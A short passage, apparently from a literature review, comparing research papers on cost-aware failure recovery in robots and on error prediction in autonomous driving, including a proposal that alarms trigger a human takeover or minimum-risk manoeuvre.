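The habits of considering costs and actions have clearly survived, and these papers take them further than the Oxford group did. Both papers that count costs involve robots that can stop after a failure and try again. The two driving papers focus on predicting errors, although a missed object can do far more harm on a road than on a workbench. Keser and Knoll suggest that an alarm could prompt a human takeover or a minimum-risk manoeuvre, but they test neither. Doing so would require a cost for each needless takeover, which would differ between an empty car park and a busy motorway.
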